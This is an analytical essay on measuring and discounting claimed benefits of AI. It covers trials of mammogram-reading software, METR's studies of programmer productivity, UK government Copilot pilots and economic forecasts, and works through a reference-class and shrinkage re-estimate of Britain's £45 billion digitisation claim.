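For administrative work, the best comparison is AI note-taking, which saved doctors about half an hour a day in the more favourable of two American trials. Accenture had assumed nearly three times as much. Its assumption that nurses would save 51% of their time can be right only if they spend at least half their time on paperwork and similar tasks. That figure is also hard to reconcile with Accenture's estimate of $18 billion a year for all administrative work. The United States had roughly three million registered nurses earning about $75,000 each, so half of their time was worth around $115 billion a year, six times that estimate. Accenture must have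 assumed that few nurses would use the tools or that hospitals would save little money from the time freed, but it published neither assumption.

National accounts can't show whether AI saves the forecast $150 billion, because American health spending grew by more than twice that amount in 2024 alone. But the three largest items make up more than half of the forecast, and no measurements so far support savings as large as those forecast for any of them.

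### Two generations of software for reading mammograms

Accenture put automated image diagnosis second from the bottom of its list, yet there is now better evidence for it than for anything ranked above it. US regulators approved an earlier attempt, computer-aided detection, in 1998. This software marks suspicious spots on a mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) after a radiologist has read it, so that the radiologist can look again. Freer and Ulissey (2001) tested it on 12,860 women at a clinic in Texas, reading each mammogram first without the marks and then with them, and found 19.5% more cancers with the marks. Medicare began to pay extra for it, and by 2008 radiologists were using it for about three quarters of American mammograms.

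The results in ordinary clinics were much worse. Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 43 centres, seven of which introduced the software. At those seven, the share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, biopsies rose by about a fifth, and the number of cancers found did not change significantly. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. The Texas test may have overstated the software's benefit, because radiologists who know they will take a second look may take less care over the first.

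Newer systems use deep learning and are trained to recognize cancer from very large numbers of past images. The Swedish MASAI trial tested one of them on 105,934 women, whom researchers randomly assigned to screening with or without AI in 2021 and 2022. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the software in the AI group gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*.

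| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm | 38 | 48 |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds after screening has missed them. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI no worse if they could rule out a 20% increase, and they narrowly could. They did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. ICT&health's headline *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) goes too far, since chance could easily explain the differences in the number of large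 or invasive tumours.

The same article reports earlier results from the trial, in which AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and screening found 29% more cancers. The published rates imply that screening caught about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it, a difference of 76, but interval cancers fell by only about 11, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may make treatment easier for some women, but others may be treated for a tumour that would never have harmed them. Nobody yet knows whether screening with AI prevents deaths.

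The reduction in work is more certain, but it depends on what the software replaces. Most American clinics have only one radiologist read each mammogram, so they have no second reading for the software to replace.

The MASAI trial is strong evidence against assuming that every new medical AI product will disappoint. In 2020, a forecaster relying on the record of computer-aided detection would have expected deep learning to find no more cancers, but in MASAI it found more. The two products look alike to a buyer, but computer-aided detection added marks to mammograms without changing the routine for reading them. The newer software also changed the routine, by selecting which mammograms needed a second radiologist. Earlier failures are a good reason to want a large trial of the next product, but they don't justify ignoring the trial's result.

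### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

In early 2025, METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, ran a trial that recorded what people expected from AI and what they got. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 models, according to the abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*.

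Before starting, the programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Economists predicted a 39% reduction, and machine-learning researchers predicted 38%. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards, the programmers still believed AI had saved them 20% of their time.

These programmers knew their projects unusually well, so they had less to gain from AI than someone new to the code. The models they used are also long out of date. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with better tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the original group and 4% for the new one, but both confidence intervals include zero.

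METR doesn't trust those figures either, because by then many programmers refused to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks for which AI was not allowed. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that benefit most from AI, and METR thinks the true time saving is likely larger.

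A reanalysis gives some idea of how much larger the speedup might be if the missing tasks were included. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a speedup of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the missing tasks resembled this second group, including them would not make the overall effect huge. But programmers presumably held back the tasks on which they expected the largest savings, and nobody timed those tasks.

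METR then surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026 about how AI had changed their work. The median answers were 1.4 to 2 times as much value and 3 times the speed (METR, 2026). Respondents also estimated that the value of their work in March 2025 was 1.3 times what it would have been without AI. METR's trial had measured a slowdown in that period, although in a different group of people.

METR gives several reasons to doubt the reported gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed replied. Its own staff, who know about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, reported smaller gains than any other group. Seven people gave at least two answers of tenfold or more, and METR was confident that the two whose work it could examine had overstated the change. Gains in speed can also be larger than gains in value. Someone who uses AI to build a colourful display of their data in an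 hour may have saved a week, but on a display they would otherwise never have made.

The newest experiment gave everyone an AI model, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without one. Participants in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) had eight hours to speed up a program for training AI models. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were 1.8 times as fast.

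| Date | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 programmers, with and without AI | 19% more time with AI |
| Late 2025 | 10 of the same programmers | 18% less time, probably an underestimate of the saving |
| Late 2025 | 47 new programmers | 4% less time, probably an underestimate of the saving |
| Early 2026 | 349 people's own estimates | 1.4 to 2 times the value |
| Late 2026 | Newer model against older one, on one task | 1.8 times as fast |

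The last result is from a pilot on a single task with a clear measure of success. AI is well suited to such tasks, so the result doesn't show how much faster people do their ordinary work with it. It is still a large gain over a model that was far ahead of those in the first trial. We can learn very little from the early 2025 result about the tools programmers use now, but it remains good evidence that people can be wrong about whether a tool saves them time.

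### From individual programmers to finished software

Companies care more about how much useful software they produce than about how long a task takes. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers during the first four months of 2026. They estimate that engineers who took up AI agents, which can carry out a series of steps on their own, had about 24% more pull requests (proposed changes to a program) merged, or accepted, than they would have had otherwise.

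The engineers already had older AI tools, so the 24% gain is in addition to anything those tools had added. It lasted all four months, whereas the gains in some earlier studies faded. But engineers chose whether to use the agents, and the study comes from a company that sells one of them. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also acknowledge that the number of merged changes does not measure the value delivered; an agent can split one change into three.

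Evidence from other companies suggests that some of the extra code is held up before it reaches customers. According to the technology publisher O'Reilly, CircleCI, which runs automatic tests on software, analyzed 28 million test runs. Activity rose by 59%, but for the median team, work on the main version of the program, the one customers eventually get, fell by 7%. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, reports data on 22,000 developers whose individual gains had lasted. However, time spent reviewing code, bugs per developer and failures per change had all grown several times faster than those gains.

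Both datasets come from companies that sell tools for managing software development and benefit if customers worry about bottlenecks. But one would expect reviews to slow when programmers can produce code faster than their colleagues can read it.

### Office assistants in the British government

The British government has tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook, in several overlapping trials. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (UK government, 2025) describes the largest, which gave licences to 20,000 staff at 12 organisations. Users said they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, but nobody timed the work and there was no comparison group. In its press release, the government converted this figure to "nearly 2 working weeks per person, per year" and linked it to a plan to save £45 billion with technology.

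The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP, 2026) surveyed 1,716 staff with Copilot and 2,535 without it, asked both groups how long routine tasks took them, and adjusted for differences such as job, grade and enthusiasm for AI. It estimates that Copilot saved 19 minutes a day, about a quarter less than in the larger trial. However, the staff with Copilot had volunteered or been nominated for their licences, and both groups estimated their own times.

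The 19-minute figure is also unclear. DWP reports savings of 26 minutes a day on searching for information and 25 on writing emails, so 19 minutes can be the total daily saving only if some of the other six tasks took longer with Copilot. If it is the average saving per task, the eight tasks together would save about two and a half hours a day, which is hard to believe.

The Department for Business and Trade took a more sceptical approach in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). It asked staff with Copilot to keep a diary for a week, and 300 of about 1,000 supplied usable ones. If someone didn't use Copilot's output, or did a task only because they had Copilot, the department counted the time as lost. The other two trials didn't account for these added tasks. Counting them as lost time is somewhat harsh on Copilot, since a new task can be worth doing.

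After this adjustment, most kinds of task still showed small time savings, but scheduling and making images took longer. The department also watched six people do set tasks with Copilot and five do them without it, far too few people for a precise estimate. People with Copilot made slides about seven minutes faster, but the slides were worse and needed corrections, according to Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost*.

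The department found no evidence that the time savings had made it more productive. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement, but only six of them gave their views, so there may still have been one. Microsoft's usage records provide a check on the larger trial's figure of 26 minutes saved per day. Licence holders at this department used Copilot an average of 1.14 times per working day. To save 26 minutes a day, they would have had to save about 23 minutes with each use, which is plausible for summarising a long meeting but not for drafting an email.

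Satisfaction was still high. At the Department for Business and Trade, 72% of users were satisfied with Copilot, and many neurodivergent staff found it especially helpful. These are benefits, but they don't reduce the number of staff a department needs.

The reported saving in a separate government trial of AI for programmers was 56 minutes per day. Civil Service World's *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* notes that the trial's report warned of optimism bias and that staff might have counted some savings twice. The warning appears near the end, but it should be more prominent because programmers in METR's first trial misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points.

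### Forecasts for the whole economy

Forecasts of AI's effect on the economy differ enormously, mostly because of what they assume about how much work it will change.

| Forecast | Main assumption | Predicted gain |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs (2023) | AI could do a quarter of all work tasks | 1.5 percentage points a year on US productivity growth, for ten years after wide adoption |
| McKinsey (2023) | AI and other technologies could automate activities that take up 60 to 70% of employees' time | 0.1 to 0.6 points a year until 2040 from generative AI |
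| Acemoglu (2024) | AI changes 4.6% of tasks within ten years | At most 0.66% in total over ten years |
| Anthropic (2025) | Tasks take 80% less time with AI, and everyone adopts it within ten years | 1.8 points a year for ten years |

The economist Daron Acemoglu's calculation in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* has the same structure as the other advance estimates:

1. AI could affect 19.9% of the work in the American economy.
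2. Using it will be profitable within ten years for 23% of that work, which leaves 4.6%.
3. AI cuts the labour cost of these tasks by 27%. Labour is a little over half of all costs, so their total cost falls by 14.4%.
4. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%.

The 27% figure came from experiments with the AI models of 2022 and 2023, which could do far less than current ones. Goldman Sachs's 1.5 percentage points a year would compound to about 16% over ten years, more than 20 times Acemoglu's figure. Unlike Goldman Sachs's estimate, Acemoglu's leaves out growth from additional investment, but that explains only a small part of the gap.

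Anthropic's estimate is the most unusual because its own model, Claude, supplied the data. Claude reviewed 100,000 of its conversations with users and estimated how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimate left out the time people spend checking the output outside the conversation. It also counted tasks that Claude had failed, and when Anthropic later allowed for these, the estimate fell from 1.8 points to roughly 1.0 to 1.2. RAND had made a similar error when its estimate for electronic health records excluded hospitals where the records hadn't worked.

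By 2026 the most visible effect of AI on the American economy was a modest boost from building data centres. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that the construction had raised GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the rise in share prices that accompanied the boom. The effect of construction is small because the country imports most of the equipment. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also find that the contribution to growth shrinks once imports are subtracted.

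*Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported a calculation by Furman that almost all GDP growth in the first half of 2025 came from investment in data centres and information technology. That calculation removed the technology spending from GDP and left everything else unchanged. A later calculation, which found a much smaller effect, estimated what would have happened without the boom, when imports and interest rates would both have been lower.

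Neither figure measures the benefit of using AI. Building a data centre adds the same amount to GDP whether or not anyone ever uses it, and the formula for an advance estimate counts its price as a cost. Furman left productivity gains out of the model and describes the signs of them as "debatable and not large".

In July, Furman thought AI might have added about half a percentage point in total to American productivity since 2019, according to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai. He estimated that perhaps one company in ten had learned how to gain a lot from AI, that most had hardly begun, and that some were temporarily less productive because they had hired people to work out how to use it. He expected productivity growth to rise from 1.5% to about 2.5% a year, and dismissed the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for.

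Other economists see even smaller effects so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds small effects on productivity and attributes most of the recent rise in productivity growth to causes that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* points to a measure of productivity that excludes gains from extra equipment and from working people and machines harder. That measure grew by only 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while output per hour grew by about 2.5%. It varies a lot, however, so one year of data is weak evidence.

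None of this refutes Goldman Sachs, whose forecast was for the period after wide adoption. Carollo and colleagues find that most companies still use AI little or not at all, and they expect large and lasting effects eventually. Acemoglu's forecast may be harder to defend. If Furman's estimate of half a point is right, the economy has already made much of the gain that Acemoglu expected over ten years, and the models have improved greatly since. But Furman's estimate is a judgement about a quantity that nobody can observe directly.

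### Forecasts of what AI would be able to do

Forecasts of AI's abilities, as opposed to its benefits, have often been too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, arranged for professional forecasters to predict what AI models would score on several tests a year later. They expected the best model to solve 12.7% of a set of competition maths problems, and it solved 50.3%. On an exam covering 57 subjects, they expected a score of 57%, and the result was about 68%. They were much closer on two tests of recognising images and videos, and slightly too optimistic on one of them.

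The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022. Participants estimated the chance that AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils, by 2025. AI specialists put it at 8.6%, and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, put it at 2.3%. Models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that level in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Carollo and colleagues cite this as a sign that AI is already speeding up research.

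More recent forecasts have done better, which may be because people have got used to fast progress. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest collected predictions for the end of that year. The typical forecasts of AI test scores were fairly accurate or a little high, but the typical forecast of AI companies' revenue was only about half of what they earned.

It is also becoming difficult to tell how fast AI is progressing. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Most of the evidence from inside the leading companies is secret. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research at that company. METR was able to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most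 of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR said much of that evidence also had more than one plausible interpretation.

### How abilities can grow faster than benefits

AI can progress rapidly while its measured benefits remain small. Suppose a team of programmers spends 30% of its time writing code, 20% reviewing it, and 50% on everything else, such as finding out what customers want. The table shows how much the team produces in the same number of hours when AI changes the first two.

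| Writing code | Reviewing code | Time per finished piece of work | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | As before | 100 | 1.00 |
| 10 times as fast | As before | 73 | 1.37 |
| 100 times as fast | As before | 70.3 | 1.42 |
| 10 times as fast | Takes twice as long | 93 | 1.08 |
| 10 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 55 | 1.82 |

Making AI another ten times as fast at writing code adds only about 4% to the team's output, because writing code no longer holds the team up. A coding test would show a very large improvement over the same period. If the code written this way also takes twice as long to review, most of the gain disappears.

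The effect on the economy is smaller still. If one company in ten raises output by the full 37% and the others gain nothing, average output rises by 3.7%, and only in the kind of work that AI has changed.

Mathematics is an exception that fits this explanation. A computer can check a formal proof quickly, so review doesn't cause a delay when AI writes proofs faster. The mammogram trial is similar, because a radiologist was already reading every image and could act on the software's advice at once. A new drug still needs years of trials in patients, however quickly AI designs it.

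The last row of the table also shows why today's small benefits may not last. Companies already use AI to review code as well as write it. If it becomes reliable enough for people to stop checking everything, the same team's output could rise from 1.37 to 1.82 times its old level, even if AI writes code no faster. Forecasts based only on the small gains of previous years would then probably be too low.

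## How to discount a claimed benefit of AI

Readers can assess a claimed benefit of AI by recalculating the figure from its components, comparing the result with how similar estimates turned out, and writing down each judgement so that others can change it. This is better than rejecting every large claim, which will eventually be as wrong as believing them all.

### Five steps

1. Classify the figure as potential benefit, a conditional forecast, a plain forecast or a target. An estimate of potential needs a discount for everything that might not happen, while a careful forecast may already include one.
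2. Recover the scope, reach, gain per use and unit value. If the publisher gives a total and only some of the terms, division may supply the rest.
3. Replace each term with a range from measured cases.
4. Subtract what would have happened anyway, and then the costs.
5. Attach a date. Without one, a benefit that arrives in 2050 still counts as a success.

If each of the four terms turns out to be 80% of its assumed value, the benefit is only 41% of the estimate (0.8⁴), even though no single term is badly wrong.

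Ranges need more care. Suppose each term has a one in ten chance of falling below its low end. If the errors are unrelated, the chance that all four do so is one in 10,000, so multiplying the four low ends gives an absurdly pessimistic result. A rough way to combine the ranges is to multiply the midpoints and calculate the spread separately:

ln R = √[(ln R₁)² + (ln R₂)² + (ln R₃)² + (ln R₄)²]

Here R₁ to R₄ are the ratios of the high end to the low end of each term's range, and R is the same ratio for the result. If every high end is twice the low end, the result varies by a factor of 4, compared with 16 if all the extremes coincide. The true factor is larger than 4 if the errors are positively correlated, as they may be when a tool that works less well than expected is also adopted more slowly.

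### Reference-class forecasting

Reference-class forecasting corrects a new estimate using the forecasting errors in similar finished cases (the reference class), without asking why this project should be different. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman called this the "outside view". According to Flyvbjerg and Bester, Britain and Denmark have made the method mandatory for some public investment. Flyvbjerg helped develop the method, so he isn't a neutral judge of it, but he and Bester also cite favourable evaluations by other researchers.

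The UK Treasury's guidance on optimism bias applies the idea to costs. For projects that develop equipment or software, it recommends adding 10% to 200% to the estimated capital cost. Officials start at 200% and reduce the addition as the project team shows it has dealt with particular risks. A £10 million software project therefore starts with a budget of £30 million, and managing the risks can reduce that to £11 million.

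The Treasury's standard percentages cover costs and delays, so a forecaster has to find another class for benefits. Suppose a regulator expects a new car-safety device to save 1,000 lives, and takes as its class the eight rules whose results ranged from 0.13 to about 2.5 times the forecast:

- The median ratio is 0.49, so the corrected forecast is 490 lives.
- Three of the eight rules met their forecast, so the chance of saving 1,000 lives is about 38%.
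- Six of the eight produced at least 40% of their forecast, so a regulator who wants a three in four chance of success should count on 400.

Eight cases are too few for precise percentages, but even a small class gives a spread as well as an average.

### Shrinkage

Shrinkage moves an estimate towards the average of its class, by more the noisier the estimate is:

corrected estimate = w × claim + (1 − w) × class average

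w = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + error variance)

Suppose a small trial finds that an AI tool saves 30% of the time on a task. Similar tools save 10% on average, and their true savings have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. The trial's error has a standard deviation of 12 points. Squaring the standard deviations gives variances of 64 and 144, so w = 64 ÷ (64 + 144) = 0.31, and the corrected estimate is 16%. A larger trial with an error of only 4 points would give w = 0.8 and a corrected estimate of 26%.

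The formula also applies to the hospital that picks the highest of ten estimates for equally good projects. Because the true values don't vary, w is zero, and the hospital should expect the average, 100, rather than 146.

Shrinkage assumes that an estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. That is doubtful if the seller ran the trial, so the bias should be removed before shrinkage is applied. Developers' studies of school programmes found gains 1.7 times as large as independent studies did. Applying the same ratio to an AI tool is a guess, but it would reduce the 30% to about 18%, and shrinkage would then reduce that to 12%.

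### The £45 billion claim

The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *State of digital government review* (January 2025) estimated the savings and productivity benefits of "full potential digitisation" at over £45 billion a year. The consulting firm Bain & Company delivered the review, according to The Stack's *HMG sees £45 billion jackpot if it gets it right*. In its press release, the government described the potential benefit as a present loss, with public services "missing out on" £45 billion, and the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, called the sum a "jackpot".

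Ministers explained the method in April. A written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Electronic Government* (2025) divides the total into £36 billion from automating routine tasks, £4 billion from moving services online and £6 billion from reducing fraud. These add up to £46 billion, presumably because of rounding. Officials had analysed part of the public sector and scaled up the result to cover the rest. The written answer describes that part as the civil service. But Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, told the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in a letter that it was central government, the health service and the police.

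Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target* gives more of the letter. Clark called the £36 billion figure conservative, gave an upper bound of £72 billion, and estimated that AI could reduce current spending by 31%. The letter gave no date for the savings and said that officials still had to work out the cost of achieving them.

When an MP asked why the 2025 Spending Review left out the £45 billion, the Treasury minister Darren Jones replied that it was "a long-term estimate of the potential benefits", according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). By then the wording had also softened. The review had said "over" £45 billion, but in June Clark told Parliament "up to £45 billion", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Digital Technology* (2025).

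Laura Gilbert, the government's former head of AI, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the method was "perfectly good" but that the figure was "a guess". She expected some large, easy savings, followed by many projects that would each save perhaps 1% and occupy people who could be doing something else. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, objected to the missing date and to the extrapolation. By June 2026 the committee had become harsher. Its *Rewiring the state* (2026) listed the "supposed" £45 billion under hype and warned that such projections demoralise civil servants.

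### Recovering the terms

The £36 billion for automation is most of the total and the easiest part to analyse. Britain has roughly six million public employees, who cost about £250 billion a year including pension and tax contributions. Cutting that by 31% would save £78 billion, close to the upper bound of £72 billion, which is twice £36 billion. Officials may therefore have applied a saving of about 31% to the whole pay bill and then halved the result to be cautious.

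A later official estimate supports this reading. The UK government's *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026) puts the potential benefit of AI in the civil service at £6.3 billion a year. Of this, £1.1 billion is cost reductions, equal to 5.3% of salaries. That implies total salaries of about £21 billion, so the full £6.3 billion is about 30% of salaries. The same document credits AI with automating 25% of tasks in health, 29% in the police and about a third in education.

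Officials had a language model score the tasks in 200,000 civil service job descriptions by how far current AI tools could help with them or do them. This is a reasonable way to find out where AI might be useful. But a high score doesn't mean anyone has saved the time, and job descriptions are a poor record of what people do all day.

The framework also equates £5.2 billion of productivity gains with 5.2 million working hours, which would make an hour worth £1,000. The hours figure is probably wrong, because about half a million civil servants work some 800 million hours a year, and a quarter of their time would be 200 million hours.

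### A range for 2030

The claim has no date, so this calculation uses the financial year 2030–31. It replaces the assumed saving on pay with four terms.

| Term | Low | High | Reason for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: share of the £250 billion paid to staff with a lot of desk work | 40% | 70% | Many nurses, teachers and carers spend most of their day with people |
| Reach: share of those staff who use AI routinely | 40% | 80% | Doctors with AI note-taking used it in about 30% of visits, but habits are changing |
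| Gain per use: share of working time saved | 4% | 15% | Office trials found 19 to 26 minutes a day, or 4 to 6%; the high end allows for better tools |
| Unit value: worth of the freed time compared with pay | 50% | 90% | Staff will spend some of it on work of little value |

Shrinkage gives a similar central estimate for the gain per use. Suppose the claimed saving is 30% of working time and the average in comparable trials is 6%. If the standard deviation of true savings is 5 points and the error of a figure based on job descriptions is 15 points, then w, the weight on the claim, is 0.1 and the corrected saving is 8.4%. The last two inputs are judgements, but with a standard deviation of 5 points, w stays below a third unless the error is less than about 7 points.

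Multiplying the midpoints of the four ranges (the geometric means, since the terms multiply) gives about £4 billion a year. The combined range is £1.7 billion to £9 billion. If all four terms were at their lowest values, the result would be £0.8 billion, and if all were at their highest, £19 billion.

The other two parts are smaller:

- Moving services online: the framework puts the potential at £1.5 billion, well below the earlier £4 billion. It assumes that 90% of users go online. If a third to four fifths of the saving arrives by 2030, and 20 to 40% of that would have happened anyway, £0.3 billion to £1 billion remains.
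- Fraud and error: no good measured case is available, so this is the weakest judgement. If 10 to 40% of the £6 billion arrives, the benefit is £0.6 billion to £2.4 billion.

The three parts add up to between £2.6 billion and £12.5 billion, with a central estimate just under £6 billion. To estimate what the technology is worth, the pay part needs no further subtraction for the baseline, because measured gains per use already compare work with and without AI. To estimate what a particular government programme contributed, one would have to subtract the gains from AI that staff would have adopted without it.

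If AI could help every public employee, nine in ten used it, and their freed time was worth 80% of their pay, it would have to save them 20% of their time to yield the full £36 billion. That is one day a week for each nurse, teacher or clerk who used it. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State* forecasts a saving of about a fifth.

### Money and costs

Little of the benefit would reduce public spending. The government calls a saving "cash-releasing" if a department can produce the same output for less money. In the framework's estimate for the civil service, cost reductions are 17% of the benefit. That share of the £4 billion above is about £0.7 billion. In 2025, ministers had said they expected a "sizable proportion" of the £45 billion to be cash-releasing.

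Employers can turn saved time into money by cutting jobs, but much of the time saved in the public sector is that of workers in short supply. The Tony Blair Institute's *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public Sector Workforce* excludes 2.3 million of these workers (teachers, doctors, nurses and care workers) from its job cuts. It assumes they would do less unpaid overtime and give better care, which is worthwhile but doesn't lower the pay bill.

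Costs could easily be as large as the benefits. The public sector spent £26 billion on digital technology in 2023, about 30% less than comparable organisations, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Catching up would take roughly another £11 billion a year. That is more than the middle estimate of the benefit, though much of it would buy security and reliability, so not all of it is a cost of achieving the claimed £45 billion benefit.

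Two other figures allow a rough check on the range above. In 2025 departments planned almost £14 billion of efficiency gains by 2028–29 from all causes, £9 billion of it in the health service, according to the Institute for Fiscal Studies. Their budgets depended on these gains, so the plans are more informative than an estimate of potential savings. However, HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026) reports £9.2 billion of efficiencies in a single year. If digital tools produced even half of that, the range is too cautious, but the published totals don't show how much they produced.

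### Choosing the class

The outside view gives very different answers depending on the class.

| Reference class | Share of the estimate realised | Applied to £45 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Data analytics in the European public sector, after five years | 10–20% | £4.5–9 billion |
| Large IT projects, average | 44% | £20 billion |
| Eight car-safety rules, median | 49% | £22 billion |
| Public works, average | 94% | £42 billion |

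An analyst free to choose any class in this table could support almost any conclusion. Two safeguards are to choose the class before looking at its results and to match cases by what has to go right rather than by the name of the technology. The £45 billion depends on thousands of offices changing how they work, as data analytics did, whereas airbags only have to be installed at the factory. The first class is also an estimate of potential, like the £45 billion. These two similarities make it the best match, although McKinsey was judging its own estimates.

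IT projects are a more favourable class because somebody had already approved and paid for them, which nobody has done for much of the £45 billion. They make a sensible upper limit for 2030. The two classes and the rebuilt figure together give a fair range of £3 billion to £20 billion a year before costs, with about £7 billion, or 16% of the claim, most likely.

Britain's own record would be the ideal reference class if anyone had measured it properly. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023) counts 11 digital strategies across government in 25 years, all of which aimed to improve efficiency and replace old systems. The repeated attempts suggest that earlier strategies left much undone, but they don't show what share of the promised savings was achieved.

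One earlier estimate appears to have been too low, but the total reported later includes savings that the estimate did not cover. The UK government's *Digital Efficiency Report* (2012) estimated savings of about £1.2 billion during the spending period then under way. The Government Digital Service's *How digital and technology transformation saved £1.7bn last year* (2015) reported more than that for one year alone. However, the estimate was about putting transactions online, while the later total includes savings from controlling departments' IT spending and closing websites. The two figures therefore do not show that British digital forecasts are too modest.

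Past results for a class of AI products may not predict how a new one will perform. The record of computer-aided detection, for example, was a poor guide to newer mammogram software. Once a product has had a large trial of its own, that trial should get nearly all the weight, and the record of its class should hardly matter.

### Does the correction count the same doubt twice?

IT projects fall short partly because staff don't use the systems, and the rebuilt estimate already allows for low use. Multiplying its £6 billion by the IT projects' 44% would give £2.6 billion, but it would discount for low use twice. The two methods are separate ways to discount the same claim, so an analyst should compare their results instead of multiplying them.

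Shrinking an estimate after adjusting it for the average shortfall of finished projects also corrects for some of the same error twice. Finished projects fall short partly because organisations chose the ones with the highest estimates, so their average shortfall already includes some of the error that shrinkage removes. With enough finished cases, the cleanest solution is to plot results against claims and fit one line, which corrects for bias and noise together. Too few AI projects have both a published claim and a measured result for this to work yet.

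Discounting can be tested on NHTSA's 1984 forecast for airbags, which had a midpoint of 6,840 lives saved a year. The two airbag rules can't be part of the class used to correct their own forecast. The median ratio for the other six car-safety rules is 0.8, which lowers the midpoint to about 5,500. That is closer to the recent count of about 2,800, but still almost twice as high. One test based on six cases proves little, but this one doesn't suggest that the method discounts too much.

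### Unlisted benefits and very large ones

A reference class built from measured benefits can't correct for a benefit that nobody measured. The £45 billion estimate, for instance, leaves out the time people spend dealing with public services. The UK government cites an estimate of 12 hours a year for the average user, worth over £4 billion in total. Its own 2025 review put the time at a week and a half, or about 56 hours if that means working weeks. Halving that time would be worth around £2 billion on the first figure and £9 billion on the second, which is more than the most likely saving for the state.

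Unlisted benefits should have their own line in the estimate, with their own range. Raising the gain per use to account for them would mix a guess into a figure that looks measured. Unlisted harms, such as wrongly refused welfare claims, need their own line too.

A small chance of a very large benefit is harder to discount. Suppose there is a 5% chance that AI does so much office work by 2030 that it yields £100 billion a year, and otherwise the benefit is £7 billion a year. The expected benefit is then £11.7 billion, two thirds more than the most likely benefit. The shrinkage formula doesn't help, because it assumes that true values cluster around the average and that extremes are very rare.

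Whether to use the likely outcome or the expected value depends on the decision. A finance director setting next year's budget should use the likely outcome, because the budget fails if the money doesn't arrive. A government deciding whether to spend a little preparing for much better AI should use the expected value. But a promoter can justify any total by adding a small chance of an enormous gain, so the 5% chance needs separate justification.

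### Whether AI breaks the comparison

The best argument against basing the discount on past technologies is that they changed little after adoption, while AI keeps improving. A hospital that bought a records system in 2005 had much the same system five years later, whereas an office that bought access to an AI model in 2024 can use a far better one today with little extra effort. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated what the next models could do, and a discount based on old trials repeats that mistake.

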